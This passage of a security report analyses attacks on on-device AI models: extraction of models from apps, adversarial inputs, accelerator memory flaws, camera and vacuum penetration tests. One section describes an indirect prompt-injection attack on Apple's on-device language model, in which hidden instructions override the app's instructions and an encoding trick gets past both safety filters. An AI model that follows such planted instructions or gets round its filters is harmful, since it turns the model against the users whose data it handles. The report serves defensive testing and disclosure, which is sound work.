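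The differences between stores matter more than these errors. Only 26 per cent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 59 per cent on Tencent My App and 66 per cent on 360 Mobile Assistant. The overall figure of 41 per cent unprotected mainly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps. On Google Play alone, 74 per cent were unprotected.

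Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 to 2023. They also describe a count from 2019 made with a tool called DL Sniffer.

| Count | Apps examined | Models found | Share without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL Sniffer (2019) | 16,500 from Google Play | 211 | 81% of models |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | 46,753 from three stores | 6,522 | 65% of models; 41% of apps |
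| Nayan and colleagues (2024) | About 210,000 packages from several stores | About 16,500 | 49% of models; 34% without duplicates |

The 65 per cent in the second row is 4,254 of 6,522 models. The paper gives 77 per cent, which doesn't match its counts.

The three counts in the table used different stores, so the steady improvement they seem to show may not be real. Within Nayan and colleagues' collection, the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023. Their data end too early to show whether makers have become more careful since.

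Developers sometimes have good reason to leave a model unencrypted, since there is little point in hiding a file that anyone can download from its publisher. Going by the rounded totals, each unprotected model in Nayan and colleagues' collection appeared about eight times on average, and each protected one about four times. One likely reason is that many developers use public models.

### Copying encrypted models from memory

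Encryption protects a model file only until the app needs to use it. To test what happens then, Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, for someone who runs the app on their own phone:

1. Insert extra code into the running app with Frida, a widely used tool for this purpose.
2. Note the size of each large block of memory that the app reserves.
3. Copy each block just before the app releases it. By then the block contains the whole decrypted model, and few apps erase it first.
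4. Look for a block of the same size as the encrypted file, or for words and codes typical of known model formats.
5. Open the copy with ordinary model-reading software to check that it is valid.

The paper's abstract states that this worked for 66 per cent of the apps that protect their models, but that figure is based on few apps. The researchers tried 82 apps, managed to start the machine-learning function in 29 and extracted models from 18, which is 62 per cent of the 29 or 22 per cent of the 82. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 77 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers favoured widely reused models when they chose the Chinese apps.

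Many of the other apps required a local phone number or bank account before they would start the function. That stopped the researchers but would not stop a local criminal who has both. Each successful extraction can also affect more than one app because apps reuse models, and the extracted models appeared in 347 apps in all.

One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. ModelXtractor still extracted six models from the app, because the runtime can't run a model until it is decrypted.

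Nayan and colleagues tried the tool again on newer apps. Their collection contained only 27 different encrypted models in formats the tool can handle. They picked ten at random and could not extract a complete and useful model from any of them. Some apps resisted the inserted code, and others, as before, required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, so this result does not contradict the earlier 18 out of 82 (22 per cent). Both attempts suggest that extracting models from memory requires patient manual work on each app.

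Newer tools reduce that work. Nayan and colleagues also pointed out that a copied model may be useless to a thief who doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean. DeMistify, a 2024 tool, avoids this problem by using the app's own code. As Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe it, DeMistify finds the model, traces which parts of the app are needed to run it, and writes scripts that run only those parts, bypassing licence checks. It could run the model in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73 per cent). This is not the share of encrypted models it broke, but running a model is enough to try out adversarial inputs.

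### Attacks that start from a public model

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, measured how often app developers reuse models. They collected 62,822 Google Play apps from categories related to images, such as photography and shopping, and found 267 models in Google's TFLite format in 101 of them. They then compared every pair of models:

structural similarity = 2 × matching layers / total layers in both models

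Layers match only if they have the same description, size and number format and appear in the same order in both models. If a model with 30 layers and one with 32 have 28 matching layers, the similarity is 56/62, or 0.90. For pairs that scored at least 0.8, the researchers also compared the weights.

Of the 267 models, 213 had exactly the same weights as at least one other. Of these, 182 were identical models that came with Google's Mobile Vision software. Excluding those 182 leaves 85 models, of which 52 were more than 80 per cent similar in structure to a public model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's online library. The usual explanation is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a public model and retrains only its last layers for a new task.

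An attacker can therefore compute adversarial inputs on the public original and try them on the app's version. Huang, Hu and Chen did this with models from ten apps and fooled all ten, but only 23 per cent of the altered inputs worked. That was still more than three times the success rate of attacks that ignored the original. Smart App Attack, which uses the same weakness, succeeded against 38 of 53 apps (72 per cent). This rate counts apps, whereas the 23 per cent counts inputs, so the two cannot be compared directly. The share of apps is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the share of inputs to one with a single attempt, such as a burglar walking past a camera.

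Having the app's own model helps an attacker more than having the public original. The most effective attacks need gradients, which an attacker cannot calculate from a compiled TFLite file. REOM, another 2024 tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, converts such files back into a form that gradients can be calculated from. It converted 92.6 per cent of 244 models from real apps. Attacks with gradients then succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for attacks without them. A maker who tests only with attacks that don't use gradients would greatly underestimate the danger.

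Testers can use the same method for defence. A tool called TIM rebuilds compiled models so that testers can examine them. Rebuilding would help makers who bought only a compiled model and cannot run gradient-based tests on it. TIM's developers judged 47 per cent of the commercial apps they tested to be potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### Accelerators that act for unprivileged apps

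An operating system normally stops one app from reading or changing another app's memory. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) investigated whether a malicious app could bypass this protection through the accelerator. The paper calls this a confused deputy problem, in which an unprivileged program tricks a component with extensive privileges into using them on the program's behalf.

To run a model, an app sends the accelerator a job that specifies where to read the input and where to write the result. The accelerator reads and writes the device's memory directly, but has little information about which parts belong to which app, or to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a malicious app gives an address in another app's memory for the result, and neither the accelerator's driver nor the hardware checks that address, the accelerator overwrites the other app's data. A diagram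 in Danduri's slides, also titled *Speed Kills*, shows that the operating system restricts what an app does on the main processor but does not protect against the work that the app passes to the NPU, even though both chips share memory.

Danduri and Machiry examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found such attacks feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors have acknowledged the work, and the problem is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66425. The New Indian Express attributes the study to researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, but Danduri's slides are on the website of a different group, the PurS3 lab.

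The 100 million devices all contain an affected chip, but they have not necessarily been attacked. An attacker first needs a program on the device that is allowed to use the accelerator, which is easy to arrange if the device accepts apps from a store but much harder on a camera that runs only its maker's software. The seven vendors do not include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek, which supply the processors in most phones, so the result is weak evidence about the typical phone.

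On an affected device, though, any detector that runs as ordinary software is less trustworthy than it seems, because it relies on the operating system to keep other programs away from its data. A malicious app that can write to memory through the accelerator might raise the detector's alarm threshold, erase a query monitor's history, or change the model's weights after the device has checked their hash. IoTCloak's watchpoints, described earlier, would probably miss such a change because the write does not come from the main processor.

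A TEE gives better protection only if the hardware also keeps the accelerator out of the TEE's memory, which a tester would have to confirm for each chip. Moving everything into the TEE is rarely practical because a TEE cannot easily use the graphics chip, and Sun and colleagues found that 797 of their 1,468 machine-learning apps (54 per cent) use that chip to speed up calculations. A power monitor on a separate chip would not depend on the operating system or the accelerator, but it would still have the temperature and calibration problems described earlier.

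Danduri and Machiry propose that the device check an accelerator's memory requests when needed. In a simulator, this added about 15 per cent to the running time. Nobody appears to have measured the slowdown on a real chip. A delay of that size would matter most to products that already run their models as fast as they can.

The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky, a security company, had disclosed a deeper flaw the month before, in the BootROM of several Qualcomm chips for phones, cars and industrial equipment. The BootROM contains the code that begins secure boot, and a maker cannot normally replace that code with an update. In some cases, an attacker could use the flaw to take full control of the device, then start altered software and have it report that every later check had succeeded.

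### Why a review found no defences against adversarial examples

Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who found no on-device defence against adversarial examples, say their review covers 71 works. That number apparently includes ten earlier surveys, since they classify only 61 papers. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, once for attacks and once for defences. The searches returned 192 and 80 results, or 260 different papers once duplicates were removed. The reviewers excluded 170 of these after reading titles and abstracts, and another 29 after reading the full texts.

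Six of the 17 attack papers that remained concern adversarial examples. Of the 44 defence papers, 27 protect intellectual property, 10 protect private data, and three each deal with tampering and with physical attacks. Several of the review's rules help to explain why none concerns adversarial examples:

- Every paper had to contain one of five phrases in its title, abstract or keywords: "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML". As noted earlier, this leaves out most tests on standard picture collections.
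- Papers from before 2019 did not qualify, which excludes feature squeezing, MagNet and Lee and colleagues' activation detector.
- The reviewers sorted defences into five groups: splitting the model into parts, controlling access to it, obfuscating it, and two kinds of improvement to TEEs. No group is intended for input detectors or query monitors.
- Each paper counts once, under its main method. The review's text describes a design called FakeNN as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but its table lists FakeNN under theft only.

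Omitting "detection" from the defence search probably made less difference than it seems, because the attack search included "adversarial" and the reviewers pooled both sets of results before sorting them. A paper on detecting adversarial examples should therefore have turned up if its abstract included "TinyML". The lack of such papers is some evidence that few researchers have built and tested these defences specifically for small devices. It is not evidence that no defences exist, or that existing ones fail on such devices.

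The share of attack papers is also rough, because two papers counted under theft, on REOM and a similar tool called REDLC, go on to use the recovered models for adversarial attacks. Sorting papers by what they finally do to the model would raise the number of attack papers from six to eight of 17, or nearly half.

The individual results quoted in the review also need checking, because it gives the battery drain from the energy attack described earlier as 25 per cent in one table but 14 to 21 per cent elsewhere.

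### What vendors know, and what they could use

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors whose apps had leaked models, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime, a supplier of face-recognition software. Five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what the consequences might be. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for suitable hardware. The fifth already encrypted its models and was working on stronger protection.

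Five replies are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers had selected vendors with a known problem. The correspondence was about theft, so it does not show whether these firms monitor their models for attacks or test how the models behave. Lack of awareness is only part of the problem, since two of the vendors knew about the risk but had found nothing they could use against it.

Basic encryption adds little delay. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that developers leave models unprotected because most protection tools work only with one company's products or one type of model. The few research tools, for example, are mainly for TensorFlow, but only about 7 per cent of the models in the researchers' collection were pure TensorFlow.

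They also tested whether published research was ready for use, giving two graduate students up to a week to make each project work. The students reproduced the results of eight of the 25 attacks and 16 of the 25 defences listed in the paper's tables. Most of the other attacks had no public code, so they may be less practical than their papers suggest.

Even the projects that worked on their developers' own examples often failed on models from real apps. ML-Doctor, a toolkit that includes attacks for imitating a model from its answers, could not load any of the eight suitable models in the collection. ShadowNet, a defence that divides a model between the TEE and the graphics chip, took a lot of manual work to set up, including writing two programs for each model, and the team could not test it on the app models. The most widely available defences protected against copying a file from an app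 package, and most came from companies. Nayan and colleagues knew of no industrial defence against stealing models through side channels.

### From an extracted model to a harmed user

All of these app counts are of Android apps, so they leave out iPhone apps. They also cover almost no cameras, speakers or household appliances, because researchers can download apps in bulk from app stores but often have to extract a device's software from each product separately. A tool like ModelXRay might also miss the models in these devices, because it searches for known libraries, file endings and folder names. Wyze's model, for example, was inside a program library in a chip supplier's own format. The counts therefore can't be used to judge whether such devices protect their models better or worse than phone apps do.

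A model that someone can extract does not necessarily endanger anyone. The most worrying case in the app studies is liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a real person and not a photograph. Sun and colleagues found it in 872 apps, 59 per cent of those with embedded models. One such model appeared in 81 apps. More than 100 apps used embedded models for banking or loans. The researchers found no security-critical uses among the apps that sent data to models on a server.

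To take out a loan in someone else's name, a fraudster would need not only the liveness model but also pictures of the victim and probably the details on the victim's identity card. He would have to produce a video that passes both the liveness check and the comparison with the card, then deliver it through the phone's camera or alter the app so that it accepts a file. The lender's other checks would also have to miss the fraud. The app studies measured how easily he could get the model, and some tested altered inputs on extracted models. No study followed an attack through to a victim, so the share of apps with unprotected models, 41 per cent, is not an estimate of how many users are at risk.

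The clearest signs of actual misuse in these studies are shared licences, which can reduce makers' income. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They consider this a strong indication of illegal use, though they did not confirm each case. A licence that works offline can cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, so companies have a clear motive to avoid paying for one. Sun and colleagues also estimate that stealing a model could save $772,040 in development costs. That figure assumes five engineers working for a year, and their salaries make up 94 per cent of it. A small model adapted from a public one would cost far less to develop.

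A lack of reported cases would not prove that attacks on users are rare, either. Preparing an attack leaves no trace on the victim's device, and the victim may mistake a successful attack for an ordinary model error.

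## Penetration tests of AI components: procedure and case reports

Penetration testers examine a single product for any weakness that lets them defeat it, whereas the app studies described above checked thousands of products for one kind of weakness. For a device with an embedded model, testers combine ordinary security testing with the tests of model behaviour described earlier.

### Scope and attacker assumptions

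Before opening the device, the testers and the maker agree in writing on what the testers may attack and which attackers they will imitate. For a doorbell camera, these might be a visitor who controls only what the lens sees, a neighbour within Bluetooth range, and a buyer who can take a second unit apart. The final report states which of these attackers could exploit each weakness.

Huang and colleagues divide a phone's AI system into four layers: the code that prepares the input, the model and its accompanying files, the runtime, and the hardware that isolates them from other programs. A test plan can use the same division. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, recommends also examining the accelerator's drivers and the interfaces through which programs use it. If the device depends on the maker's servers,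 the plan has to include those too.

The testers need at least three units. They take one apart, leave one unmodified, and register the third to a different customer account. With two accounts, they can check whether one customer's credentials give access to another customer's device, without involving a stranger's data.

### Finding the model and testing the code around it

Testers obtain the device's software from the maker's website, from an update, or by reading the flash memory. They then search it for the model, runtime, preprocessing code and thresholds.

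A device may store model files that it does not use. On a Wyze Cam V3 Pro, Tracey and colleagues found six model files whose names suggested that they detected faces, vehicles and number plates. No program on the camera referred to these files, and the camera worked normally after the researchers deleted them. The person detector was in the program library described earlier, so a test of the six files would have missed it.

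Testers next examine the code around the model, because a flaw there can make an attack on the model unnecessary. They look at how the device joins a network, installs updates, downloads models and writes logs. They also check whether it accepts an edited model or threshold file, and which programs can write one. This code is ordinary software with definite right and wrong behaviour, so established security tests still apply, as NVISO explains in *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*.

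### Rebuilding a testable copy

REOM, the conversion tool mentioned earlier, restores access to gradients by rebuilding a compiled phone model in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, describe how it works:

1. Translate the model into ONNX, an open format that many tools can read and edit.
2. Turn the stored integers back into real values, using the scale and zero point in the file.
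3. Replace operations that PyTorch lacks with combinations of basic ones, such as division and addition.
4. If an operation is still unknown, try the known one with the most similar name. Accept it if the outputs differ by no more than 0.1 on 100 random inputs.
5. Load the result into PyTorch.

Existing converters could handle only 16 of the 244 app models in the researchers' test. Twenty-four models contained custom or outdated operations. Step 4 solved this problem for only 6 of them, and the other 18 were the only models that REOM could not convert. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that REOM also cannot convert models compiled with TVM, a compiler that merges layers.

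The copy is useful only if it behaves like the original. For most models, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of their range. For nine image classifiers, the copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's. The output comparison used random inputs, which look nothing like photographs, so a tester should repeat it with real pictures.

REOM starts from the stored integers, so the copy keeps the rounded weights. A backdoor that became active when the maker converted the model to integers should still be active in the copy. A scanner such as Neural Cleanse can search for it there. A compiler backdoor that depends on differences of a millionth would probably be lost. Zhou and colleagues tested only adversarial examples, not backdoors.

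Their headline result, a rise in attack success from 10 to 89 per cent, comes from one of the nine classifiers. The alterations that gave 10 per cent were also a hundred times larger than those that gave 89 per cent. The table compares alterations of the same size for the same attack method, PGD. It gives the median share of pictures that fooled the app's model, with the range over the nine classifiers in brackets.

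| Size of alteration | Computed on the rebuilt copy | Computed on a similar public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.8% (0.6–89.0%) | 0.6% (0–4.6%) |
| 0.1 | 53.8% (14.8–96.1%) | 2.7% (0.2–19.6%) |
| 1.0 | 99.9% (96.3–100%) | 12.4% (2.0–41.4%) |

Attacks made with the rebuilt copy are much stronger at every size of alteration. But with the smallest alterations, results vary so much between classifiers that one app's results are a poor guide to another's. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the smallest alterations worked at most 19 per cent of the time.

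The sizes are hard to interpret. The paper reports them as ℓ2 distances, which normally means the square root of the sum of all squared changes. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.01 would then change a typical value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level, and saving the picture in the usual 8-bit form would erase the change. The researchers probably used a different scale, so the comparison between columns is more reliable than the sizes.

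### From image files to printed pictures

Digital tests take little effort, so testers use them to find the most promising inputs before they print anything. An alteration that works in an image file may fail in front of a camera because distance, angle, focus and lighting change how it looks. Software can imitate some of these effects, but coloured light may not change a printed patch the way a digital colour filter does.

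A physical test needs controls. If a person holds up a board with a printed picture and the camera fails to detect them, the cause may be the picture or the board covering part of their body. Testers can distinguish the two by repeating the test with a blank board of the same size and with no board. With three distances, three angles, two kinds of lighting and ten walks past the camera for each combination, the three versions of the test require 540 walks. At one minute per walk, testing one picture on one camera takes nine hours.

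### Checking for alarms, and reporting the results

For every attack, testers record whether it succeeded and whether it triggered an alarm. The worst result is a successful attack that triggers no alarm. A successful attack that does trigger one may be tolerable if the warning comes in time to act on. Testers have to check for warnings on the device, in the owner's app and on the maker's servers, and count the false alarms during harmless use.

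Testers should do this on the unmodified unit, because if they have taken control of a camera and replaced its programs, they may have disabled the alarm without noticing.

The severity rating should reflect who can carry out the attack, how reliably it works, what the victim loses, and whether a detector flags it. After the maker repairs the weakness, the testers repeat the original attack and then try variations on it. If the repair involved retraining the model, they should also rerun the behavioural tests described earlier. The maker should check its other products for the same flaw.

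### Random outputs and missing pass criteria

A test of ordinary software usually has one correct result. NVISO contrasts a discount calculation, which must return 10 for an input of 100, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has many acceptable answers. Testers of a language model therefore have to define limits, such as never revealing a password, and check whether the model stays within them.

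Randomness also affects how often testers have to repeat a test. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same file, but a language model often chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a hostile prompt succeeds in 5 per cent of runs. A tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the model is safe. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 59 runs. Testers can switch off the randomness to make a result repeatable, but then they see only one of the answers that customers may receive.

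The maker should set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, the maker and the testers can agree that 3 of 300 attacks succeeded but disagree about whether the product passed. Suppose the pass mark is that no more than 1 per cent of a defined set of attacks may succeed. By the rule of three, the testers need 300 independent attempts without a success to support that claim, or about 474 if one attempt succeeds.

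Two public frameworks help testers plan. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' aims and methods against AI systems, from data collection to use. NVISO recommends using it to map what a test has covered. The AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is closer to a working checklist and groups its tests by application, model, infrastructure and data. For example, a printed picture that hides a visitor from detection is classed as evasion in ATLAS and falls under model tests in the OWASP guide.

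Either framework shows a reader which kinds of attack the testers left out. But an entry marked as covered might represent ten minutes of work or two weeks. A doorbell maker also can't use either framework to determine how many missed visitors are acceptable.

### The Wyze cameras: taking over the firmware

Tracey and colleagues' 2024 project included most of the steps of a commissioned penetration test, though it was not one, because they chose the Wyze cameras themselves. They began with an older camera, the V3, because others had already published tools for taking control of it. Using it, they learned how Wyze's cameras download and run the person detector, and then moved on to the V3 Pro.

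The V3 Pro's logs were encrypted, but every camera the researchers examined used the same fixed key. The decrypted logs showed that during set-up the camera inserted the owner's Wi-Fi network name into a system command without checking it. Anyone who supplied a specially written name could make the camera run commands of their choice with full privileges.

Wyze corrected this flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it, but the researchers had not updated their own camera and could continue testing it. In March, Wyze released a new model, the Cam V4. The company had not yet published the V4's software, so the researchers removed the flash chip from the circuit board and read it directly. They found the same flaw in the new model, and it was assigned the identifier CVE-2024-37066.

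With full control of the V3 Pro, the researchers edited the threshold and label files described earlier. They could stop the camera from detecting people or make it report a person as a package. They also ran a modified copy of the program that operates the model, so apparently no check on the camera prevented either change. They do not mention whether Wyze or the owner's app received any warning.

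The model tests took place on the V3 Pro, while the CVE concerns the V4. An attacker with full control of a V4 could probably interfere with its alerts in a similar way, but the published work does not demonstrate this.

HiddenLayer's *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024) rates the flaw at 6.8 out of 10, whereas Tenable's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) gives it 8.8. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which for this kind of flaw adds an impact value to an exploitability value and rounds up to one decimal place:

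| Assumed access | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (HiddenLayer) | 5.87 | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| Nearby network (Tenable) | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |

The two scores differ only because of the access assumed. HiddenLayer's text supports the higher score because it describes an attacker within Bluetooth range. But the flaw can be exploited only during set-up, so a burglar would presumably have to reach an installed camera and put it back into set-up mode, which supports the lower score.

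The two pages also differ on the affected product. HiddenLayer names the Cam V4 with firmware up to version 4.52.4.9887, while Tenable's entry lists the "V4 Pro" with versions before 4.50.4.9222. An owner with version 4.52.4.9887 who checked only Tenable's entry would wrongly conclude that the camera was safe.

### The Wyze cameras: holding up a picture of a dog

For the second route, the researchers tried to fool the model without changing the camera's files. They first needed a way to test pictures. They could not run the model on a computer because no emulator imitates the camera's accelerator, and a test program they wrote for the camera drew its boxes in the wrong places. They then sent pictures to the camera's own detection program and read the confidence scores from its debugging output.

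The testers digitally pasted pictures of other objects over photographs of a person and looked for the pictures that most lowered the detector's score for "person". They then printed the most effective ones and photographed them held up in front of someone. As a control, they blanked out the printed picture in the photograph and ran the detector again.

| Picture held in front of the person | Person score | Score for the pictured object | Person score with the picture blanked out |
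|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

The dog picture therefore kept the person score just below the alert threshold. This effect came from the picture itself, not merely from the board hiding the body, because the score stayed above 0.8 in the control, where a blanked-out area covered the same part. However, the camera still reported a pet, so an owner with pet alerts on might look at the video and see a person holding a picture of a dog.

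The report gives one set of scores per picture and no success rate. Tracey and colleagues write that the effect was inconsistent and that small changes in distance or angle could reverse it. They do not consider the current pictures viable for a realistic attack. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), an account of their talk at the DEF CON security conference, also reports that they consider the work too impractical to threaten camera owners. Their judgement carries some weight because HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, has a commercial reason to emphasise danger.

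The scoring system suits this second route badly. Its options for access are a network, a nearby network, a local account or physical contact, and none describes a person standing in front of a lens. If a tester chooses physical contact, high complexity and a serious loss of integrity, the score is 4.2, the same score Huckelberry and colleagues gave adversarial examples. A picture that worked once in fifty attempts could receive the same score as one that worked half the time, because the system has no field for success rate.

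### Apple's on-device language model

Apple Intelligence includes a small language model that runs on the phone or computer and that apps can use through the operating system. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a technical report from the organisation behind the RSA security conference, describes how apps reach it. As far as the researchers could tell, neither users nor apps can read the model's weights, and every request passes through two filters. The first checks the input before it reaches the model, and the second checks the answer before it reaches the app. If either finds unsafe content, the request fails.

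The researchers imagined an app that uses the model to process emails, web pages or documents. The attacker writes part of that material and hides instructions in it, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The victim only has to open the page or email in the app.

The attack had two parts. The first was a specially computed piece of text that made the model follow the hidden instructions instead of the app's. Dario Pasquini, then at RSAC, and two colleagues had developed this method earlier. The second was a long-known text-encoding trick that disguised the forbidden words so that neither filter recognised them, although they would appear normally on screen.

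For each test, the researchers drew one item at random from each of three collections: ordinary tasks, offensive or harmful sentences that the model should refuse to produce, and Wikipedia paragraphs to surround the attack. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. If the tests were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with prompts of this kind is about 67 to 83 per cent.

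A test counted as a success if the model produced the sentence the attacker had chosen. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a shorter account for general readers, warns that an attacker might also reach health data in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. The researchers tested the model by calling it through the operating system and do not report an attack on either app. The harm would depend on what each app allows the model to read and do, and on any further checks by the app's developer.

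RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps vulnerable to the attack. Its researchers counted the reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted, assumed that 0.5 to 5 per cent of customers write a review, and adjusted for downloads too old to include the feature. The assumed review rate alone accounts for the tenfold range, since 5,000 reviews would imply 100,000 customers at 5 per cent and 1 million at 0.5 per cent. Someone who uses two of the apps may also be counted twice.

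RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. It also reviewed the technical report before publication. RSAC has seen no sign that anyone used the attack against real users.

Neither account gives a success rate after the update. If the researchers repeated the 100 tests and no attack succeeded, the true success rate for those attacks could still be up to 3 per cent. An attacker who changed the disguise might do better, as adaptive attackers did against the image detectors described earlier. A retest should therefore include both the original attack and new versions of it.

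### Robot vacuums: access through the cloud

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science reports that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live cameras, microphones and maps. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's server checked that he was a genuine customer but not which vacuums were his. In nine minutes, his program collected more than 100,000 messages from other people's devices. DJI stated that the connections were encrypted, but encryption protects data only in transit, so it did not stop the server from sending Azdoufal other customers' data.

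According to DroneDJ (2026), DJI maintains that it found the flaw itself during a routine review in late January and that two outside researchers reported it later. The company released fixes on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery and fixed a separate security PIN flaw by late February.

A similar mistake affected SharkNinja vacuums. Digital Trends reports that a researcher known as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from a Shark vacuum through its debugging connection. The certificate should have identified only that vacuum, but Amazon's cloud service, which SharkNinja uses, accepted it for commands to others in the same region. An attacker could have viewed camera images and home maps, read Wi-Fi passwords and run commands on the vacuums. The researcher counted more than 1.5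 million Shark devices in one region within 24 hours. About 673,000 of them, or 45 per cent, responded in a way that suggested they would accept such commands, though not all were necessarily vulnerable.

Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a penetration tester who calls this a classic failure to distinguish authentication (establishing who is asking) from authorisation (determining what that person may do). Both companies implemented authentication but neglected authorisation. An auditor with two vacuums registered to different accounts could have found either flaw by trying to control one vacuum with the other's credentials.

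None of this involved fooling or copying a model, and the protections described in earlier sections would not have stopped anyone from watching the video. But someone who can run commands with full privileges on a vacuum could probably also replace its model or edit its thresholds, as Tracey and colleagues did on the Wyze camera, though nobody has reported doing this on a vacuum.

Such cases can also distort counts of attacks on models. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, lists the DJI flaw because the vacuums use AI to navigate. Anyone using the monitor for such a count would have to remove entries like this one.

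### How far one case report reaches

The Wyze and Apple reports each describe a working attack, which is enough to show that particular versions of the two products had particular weaknesses. They do not show how common such weaknesses are, because researchers choose products that seem promising and rarely publish unsuccessful attempts. The success rate across all the products that researchers have tried could still be low, even though both published reports describe successes.

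A report that lists no remaining weaknesses is also limited evidence, but two independent teams can improve on it. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a camera, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 flaws, so about 4 probably remain. Real testers tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also counts only flaws that at least one team had the skill and permission to look for. If the contract excluded the maker's servers, the estimate would not include a flaw like Shark's.

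The Wyze flaw returned in a newer camera, which is another reason for caution. A retest of the V3 Pro in February 2024 would have confirmed the repair, but the V4 went on sale a month later with the same mistake.

### AI-assisted testing and the repair backlog

According to Popular Science, Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) repeats this and cites Popular Science, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The case suggests that someone with a hobby project can now do work that used to require a specialist in reverse engineering, though Azdoufal is a software engineer. It does not show how much effort AI saves in an audit, because neither article states how long the work took or whether he could have done it without the assistant.

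Any savings from AI will probably vary by type of test. An AI system can read program code, decode messages between a device and its server, and write test programs. Those tasks made up most of the work in the Wyze firmware route and both vacuum cases. It can also generate thousands of hostile prompts for a language model. It cannot remove a flash chip or carry a printed image of a dog past a camera 540 times. If makers spend their budgets where AI makes testing cheapest, physical attacks on the model may receive an even smaller share of attention than they do now.

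More testers with better tools also produce more reports for the maker to assess. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, recorded a 210 per cent rise in valid reports of weaknesses in AI systems in 2025 and a 540 per cent rise in valid reports of prompt injection, according to NVISO. These figures count flaws in AI products, not flaws found by AI, and part of the growth may reflect more products and more people looking.

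Jacobs's *AI Threatens to Overwhelm Device Manufacturers With Vulnerability Data* summarises an analysis by the security company ONEKEY, which predicts that AI will soon find flaws faster than device makers can assess them. A scanner may report that a camera contains faulty code, but an engineer still has to check whether an attacker can reach that code in the finished product. The article gives no measurements, and ONEKEY specialises in the product security that makers would then need.

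The reasoning is still plausible. If a tool reports 40 possible flaws a week and the engineers can assess 25, 780 will be waiting after a year. If one in ten is real, the queue contains 78 real flaws that nobody has identified. Duplicate reports also add work. DJI says both outside researchers reported a flaw that the company already knew about.

The four cases also show how long repairs took even without a flood of reports:

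| Product | Maker learned of the flaw | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyze Cam V4 | 3 June 2024 | 11 July 2024 | 38 days |
| Apple Intelligence | 15 October 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 160 days |
| DJI Romo | Late January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | About two weeks |
| Shark vacuums | 1 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 141 days |

According to CyberInsider, SharkNinja acknowledged the report of the flaw in March but had not fixed it when the researcher published it on 13 July. SharkNinja fixed it a week later, and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) includes the company's statement that it had completely addressed the problem. The fix required only a change to the company's cloud systems, with no update to the vacuums. Finding this flaw sooner would have helped customers only if SharkNinja had also acted sooner.

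Weaknesses in a model may take longer still to repair. Wyze could correct the network-name flaw by changing a few lines of code. But to make the detector recognise a person behind a picture of a dog, the company would have to collect new training pictures, retrain and convert the model, and repeat the behavioural tests on every camera that uses it.

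## Security standards, legal duties and certification tests

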